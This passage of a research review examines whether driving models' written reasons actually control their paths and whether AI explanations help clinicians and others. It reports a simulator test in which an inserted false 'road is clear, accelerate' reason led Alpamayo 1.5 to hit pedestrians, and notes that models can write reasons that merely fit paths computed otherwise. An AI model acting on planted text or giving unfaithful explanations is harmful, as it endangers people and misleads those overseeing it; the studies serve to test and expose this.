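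Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasons and actions are only weakly coupled, but that conclusion depends on using blanked cameras as the comparison. Blanking the cameras measures how much a model needs to see, not how far the car would move if it obeyed the edited reason. Rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by about 2.1 metres on average, more than a paraphrase did. That is a large shift for a nudge within a lane, but a car travelling at 10 metres per second that obeyed a new instruction to stop would end up more than 40 metres short of its original endpoint. Because the average combines nudges and stops, it doesn't show which edits the model obeyed.

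In the object-removal test, Manalu and colleagues erased the object cited in each model's stated reason, in 157 cases for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. The new reasons no longer cited the erased object, but the new paths did not always follow those reasons. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 had written that it would nudge right around a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but its path barely changed. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often the path failed to follow the new reason.

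### Contradictory reasons

*CausalDriveBench* includes a more drastic test on a single scene, in which the car accelerates straight through a green light. The researchers replaced the model's reason with five others. One was a warning about a pedestrian near the crossing, another was that the light had turned red and the car must brake immediately, and the other three were instructions to accelerate, turn left and turn right. If the reason determined the path, the five replacements should have produced clearly different paths. The table shows the effect on two driving models, Alpamayo 1.5 and OpenREAD, when the researchers blocked other inputs.

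| Inputs besides the reason | OpenREAD | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and motion history | No effect | No effect |
| Cameras only | No effect | No effect |
| Motion history only | Some effect | No effect |
| Neither | Clear effect | No effect |

Two general-purpose models, Qwen3-VL and Cosmos-Reason2, also ignored the substituted reasons when they had camera images, and produced meaningless paths without the images. Other inputs seem to make the reason unnecessary, as with the cloned policies that rely on their own past motion. But the researchers judged the effects by eye from plotted paths, and one scene can't establish how a model usually behaves.

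Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, found a much stronger effect in the CARLA driving simulator. They inserted reasons for braking while Alpamayo 1.5 drove along an empty road. A sentence about a car ahead shortened the distance the model planned to cover in two seconds by only 0.39 metres on average. But they inserted it at every step, and after 5.9 seconds of closed-loop driving the car had travelled 20.1 metres less than without it. As a check, they reinserted the model's own reasons, which left its predicted paths exactly the same.

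They then put real obstacles in the simulated road and told the model that the road was clear and it should accelerate. The car always stopped without this false reason, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four. It still stopped every time for a car blocking the lane. The text had the most influence when the obstacle was hard to see. A drawback of making a model act on its reasons is that it will also act on mistaken ones.

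ORION gave the opposite result. Its text agreed with its actions in 74 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the situation, which was generally more often than for Alpamayo 1.5. Nguyen and colleagues took a text that ORION had written when it braked and inserted it throughout another drive. This shortened the planned distance over three seconds by 0.437 metres on average. Shuffling the words into nonsense shortened it by 0.429 metres, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.846 metres. The text therefore affects ORION's path, but its meaning does not explain the effect. Manalu and colleagues likewise found that deleting ORION's reason mattered more than reversing the decision.

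The three studies disagree about how much the text affects Alpamayo 1.5's driving. Nguyen and colleagues tested the model in CARLA, whose images are unfamiliar to it because it learned from real video. They treat the size of their effects as an upper limit, since weak vision gives the text more influence. *CausalDriveBench* found no effect. The strong visual evidence of a green light might explain this, but the text still had no effect when the researchers blocked the cameras. Manalu and colleagues tested many more scenes, in the model's native format, so the moderate effect they found is the best available estimate.

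### Training reasons and paths to agree

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, tried to make reasons more faithful through training. Their model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, such as yielding, before it outputs a path. They trained a second model, called Pinocchio, to judge five links:

- whether the description fits the image
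- whether the justification follows from the description
- whether the decision follows from the justification
- whether the path carries out the decision
- whether the path fits the justification

During reinforcement learning, the main part of the reward is

−(path error) + Σ log c,

where c is Pinocchio's estimated probability that a link is consistent. Links that look inconsistent therefore lower the reward. All the models in the table began with the same imitation training, on American data, and the test used about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

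| Further training | Path error (metres) | All five links consistent | Path fits decision | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.12 | 27.7% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
| Reward for accurate paths | 4.17 | 43.4% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Reward from a judge comparing reasons with reference reasons | 4.28 | 57.5% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
| Reward including Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

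Compared with training only for accurate paths, Pinocchio raised consistency by 18 percentage points and path error by about 4 per cent. The comparison probably favours Pinocchio somewhat, because Google's model Gemini both labelled its training data and graded the final results. However, Gemini's labels agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the link.

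The team also used Gemini to paint hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, into 66 scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio responded appropriately in both its reason and its path in 7.6 per cent of them (about five scenes), compared with 4.6 per cent (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. That difference is too small to show that consistent reasons make a model safer.

Foutter and colleagues stress that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. If the path depends on the images only through the written steps, each step has to fit the one before. But a model can also compute the path another way and write steps that fit it. The reward doesn't distinguish these cases, because training can raise it either by making the path follow from the sentence or by making the sentence better describe a path the model would have chosen anyway. The hazard test doesn't distinguish them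 either, since it changes the images and the model can write a new reason.

The two Alpamayo models offer some evidence that such training can strengthen the causal link. According to Manalu and colleagues, the released version of Alpamayo-R1 had only imitation training, while Alpamayo 1.5 also had reinforcement learning. Negating the decision moved the older model's path by 0.10 metres and the newer one's by 0.60 metres. Nguyen and colleagues also found effects three to five times weaker in the older model, but they note that Alpamayo 1.5 has a stronger language model and more training data too, so the reward for consistency may not account for the whole difference.

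## Do the explanations help clinicians, engineers and passengers?

A driving model's stated reason can match the path it takes and still not help the person who reads it. People use explanations to predict what a policy will do, to notice when it is wrong, and to decide how far to trust it. These aims can conflict. An engineer who learns that a cloned policy brakes only when the dashboard lamp is lit should trust it much less, even though the engineer can now predict its behaviour much better. If a study measured success by higher trust, that explanation would count as a failure.

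Some experiments measure the aims separately. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), people see explanations of an agent playing *StarCraft II* and then predict its next actions. They get two points for a correct prediction, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong one, and fill in a trust questionnaire afterwards. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) asks people which of two Pac-Man agents they would choose to play for them, given a particular goal. It then compares their choice with the agents' results to test whether their trust is deserved, which a questionnaire can't do.

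### A biased model and a revealing heatmap

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heatmaps keep a faulty model from misleading clinicians. The study randomised 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read cases of acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Each saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with a deliberately biased model's predictions. About half also saw heatmaps of the regions behind each prediction. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

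| Predictions | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A moderate benefit is therefore possible, but even a 7.2-point reduction would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heatmap revealed the bias by highlighting bones, which become less dense with age, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians who saw this heatmap still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

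### Right advice and wrong advice

In a more recent trial, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. For every participant, the AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and confidence. Others also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same label, or a written explanation from a language model. The table shows how AI advice changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

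| Explanation | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations helped most on average because they made people follow the AI more, and the AI was usually right. If these effects stayed the same for less accurate models, written explanations would help more than the prediction alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58 per cent of the time. So a higher average is not evidence that people can tell good advice from bad.

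Xu and colleagues also asked 153 primary care physicians to name up to three possible diagnoses for a wider range of skin conditions. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the physicians did best with the prediction alone and that wrong advice did not mislead them. This offers limited reassurance, because the physicians' first diagnosis without AI was right only 11.5 per cent of the time, which left few correct diagnoses for wrong advice to change. Members of the public were right 69.7 per cent of the time without AI, but they had an easier choice between two options. Xu and colleagues say that the two studies are not directly comparable. In both groups, wrong advice did more damage when people saw it before making their own diagnosis.

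Other experiments also found that explanations helped only when the AI was right. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised their accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. People overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 per cent) as without (40.0 per cent).

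The best evidence for explanations comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning from the language model GPT-4 were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little more than its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors.

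Their detailed results don't support that conclusion very well. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis 30.4 per cent of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 per cent with the short output. GPT-4 was also right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 per cent when it didn't, so part of the benefit may have come from better advice. In cases where the model's output was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect.

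Evidence that seems to support a wrong answer can be especially persuasive. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then with an AI's answer and its cited sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. When a physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

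These numbers are small, and physicians who were already unsure may have been more likely to see support in a source. The sources also give evidence only about skin disease, not about how the AI reached its answer.

### Can an explanation justify trust in one decision?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods can be useful for examining a model in general but are unlikely to give doctors justified trust in a decision about an individual patient. The doctor often can't tell whether the explanation for that decision makes sense and has to rely on intuition. For example, a doctor who sees a heatmap highlight a kidney assumes that the model recognised the kidney too.

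Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that this objection applies mostly to images, because a single pixel has no meaning, whereas each entry in a patient's record does. If an explanation names body mass index and glucose, a doctor can consider whether those are sensible reasons. A doctor who sees that the model has treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless can decide not to follow the model, and reports of such cases can reveal faults that affect many patients. Cinà and colleagues accept that people misuse explanations, but point out that researchers also misuse p-values, and nobody concludes that science should give up significance tests.

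Doctors can question a named variable more easily than a bright patch on a saliency map. But the name doesn't show how the model used the variable, as the two antibiotic policies with the same score illustrated.

An experiment on prescribing gives the reply a little support. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Each doctor saw some cases with no advice, some with the doses other doctors had chosen, some with doses recommended by an AI, and some with the AI's doses and the variables that most influenced those doses. The AI was a reinforcement-learning policy trained on hospital records.

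The AI's advice shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres per hour without an explanation and 85 with one. The vasopressor results were also almost identical. Some doctors commented that the listed variables did not seem physiologically plausible, which is the kind of checking that Cinà and colleagues hope for, but on average this checking did not change how closely doctors followed the advice. Because there is no agreed correct dose for sepsis, the experiment can't show whether the explanations improved prescriptions.

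The other doctors' doses are the closest match to advice from a cloned prescriber. Seeing them shifted the fluid dose by 70 millilitres per hour, a change that was not statistically significant. Doctors might therefore give less weight to a clone's advice if the hospital accurately describes it as a summary of their colleagues' habits. The comparison is only suggestive, because the other doctors' doses also differed from the AI's.

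Doctors can sometimes improve on bad advice without any explanation. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave difficult sepsis cases to 228 critical care physicians. Physicians who saw a single AI recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3 per cent of decisions, compared with 31.8 per cent if they had always followed it. They often did so by choosing a treatment close to the recommendation when it was poor. Physicians without AI advice chose the best treatment 47.1 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from 56.3 per cent. The experiment compared formats of advice and did not test explanations, so it doesn't show whether adding one would have helped or harmed.

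Trust is harder to measure than accuracy, partly because researchers often ask people whether they found an explanation useful. In Nagendran and colleagues' experiment, doctors' ratings of the explanations did not predict how closely they followed the advice. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. In its experiment, ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Seeing a model's estimates reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations based on similar training images reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further reduction could be due to chance.

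The explanations made the clinicians slightly more confident in their own estimates, but did not significantly change their trust in the model or their reliance on it. Some clinicians became less accurate. In this study, those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, contrary to what Nagendran and colleagues found. Ten people are too few to settle that disagreement, but the conflict is reason enough not to treat clinicians' approval of an explanation as a measure of its benefit. The same caution applies to the ratings from the five clinicians who found decision trees far easier to understand than a recurrent network.

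So far, the experiments mostly support Ghassemi and colleagues about single decisions. People follow advice about as often or more often when it is explained, but explanations have not reliably helped them spot bad advice. The reply by Cinà and colleagues is stronger about developers, who can use explanations to discard an implausible model before testing it on patients.

### Engineers and other observers

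An experiment by Greydanus and colleagues supports this use. They showed people videos of two agents playing *Breakout*, only one of which relied on the hint pixels described earlier. Without saliency maps, 67.7 per cent of viewers thought this agent was using the ball. With the maps, the same percentage said it was using the hint pixels, and 58.1 per cent correctly chose the other agent as more robust.

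These observers noticed a shortcut, while the clinicians in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues did not benefit from a map that revealed one. The difference in their tasks probably matters. The observers only had to judge the agents and could compare two of them over many frames, whereas the clinicians had to judge the model while diagnosing a patient. An engineer checking a cloned driving policy has a task more like the observers', and a brake lamp on the dashboard would be about as easy to spot as the hint pixels.

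Saliency maps have been less helpful for predicting what an agent will do next. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted Pac-Man's moves equally well from plain screenshots and from maps showing how much each object mattered. The maps did change some predictions. In one situation, 60 per cent of people with maps expected Pac-Man to keep moving down, while 75 per cent of those with screenshots expected it to turn left. Nearly all of the latter mentioned a cherry on that side.

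*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) compared four groups, who saw saliency maps, bars showing the agent's expected rewards, both, or neither. Fifteen people noticed that the agent behaved differently when it expected to die, and ten of them had seen saliency maps. If the groups were about equal in size, seven or eight would be expected by chance, so this is weak evidence that the maps helped. Eight people noticed that the agent was too fearful, a fault in its reward estimates, and all eight had seen the reward bars. This is much stronger evidence that the bars helped, but they can't be used with a cloned policy, which has no reward estimates to display.

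A policy summary is a global explanation that also works for cloned policies. It shows what the policy does in a few selected situations, and the reader has to infer what it does in others. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) tests whether people can do this by asking them to predict actions in situations that the summary omits, including in a simulator of HIV treatment. Its computer simulations suggest that the situations should be selected to suit how the reader generalises. Some readers may assume that similar patients get similar treatment, while others may infer a goal and predict whatever serves it. The first assumption is safer for a cloned prescribing policy, because it was trained only to match the doctors.

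To find out whether summaries or explanations of single moments are more useful, researchers have to vary the two separately. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), which builds on a 2021 study by Huber and colleagues, does this with game agents. It compares summaries of important moments with summaries of random ones, and tests whether people can rank the agent's priorities. Its local explanations again show expected rewards, so engineers would have to replace them with something like saliency maps to explain a clone.

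None of these experiments compares saliency, attention, relational explanations and symbolic plans for the same policy. The causal explanations tested in *StarCraft II* are closest to relational explanations, but they explain a reinforcement-learning agent. The evidence is weak even within medical imaging, where *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies, or 15.7 per cent, as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5 per cent accuracy unaided, 87.7 per cent with an AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent with a SmoothGrad map as well. The last increase was not significant.

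### Passengers and drivers

No one in these experiments was sitting in a vehicle, so they provide little evidence about whether an explanation helps a driver take over in time. The doctors in the study by Nagendran and colleagues took about 80 seconds per prescription. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 800 metres in that time. A driver who has to prevent a collision needs a warning they can understand almost at once, and a sentence giving the car's reasons may take too long to read.

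Passengers have more in common with the public in the trial by Xu and colleagues, because most of them can't check a driving model's reasons against expert knowledge. Written explanations increased that group's reliance on wrong advice more than the other kinds of explanation did. However, a passenger can look out of the window and may notice if an explanation mentions a vehicle that isn't there. A test should include some deliberately false reasons and measure separately whether passengers notice them and whether they feel reassured.

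### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also enable human overseers to interpret the output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. People affected by some high-risk decisions have a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the 2026 amendment postponed the main duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The later date would normally apply to prescribing software that counts as a medical device, while cars come mostly under separate vehicle-approval law. The Act doesn't explicitly require explanations to be faithful or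 prescribe a test of faithfulness. A provider could therefore try to comply with a plausible but untested heatmap, though a regulator could argue that nobody can interpret an output correctly from a false explanation.
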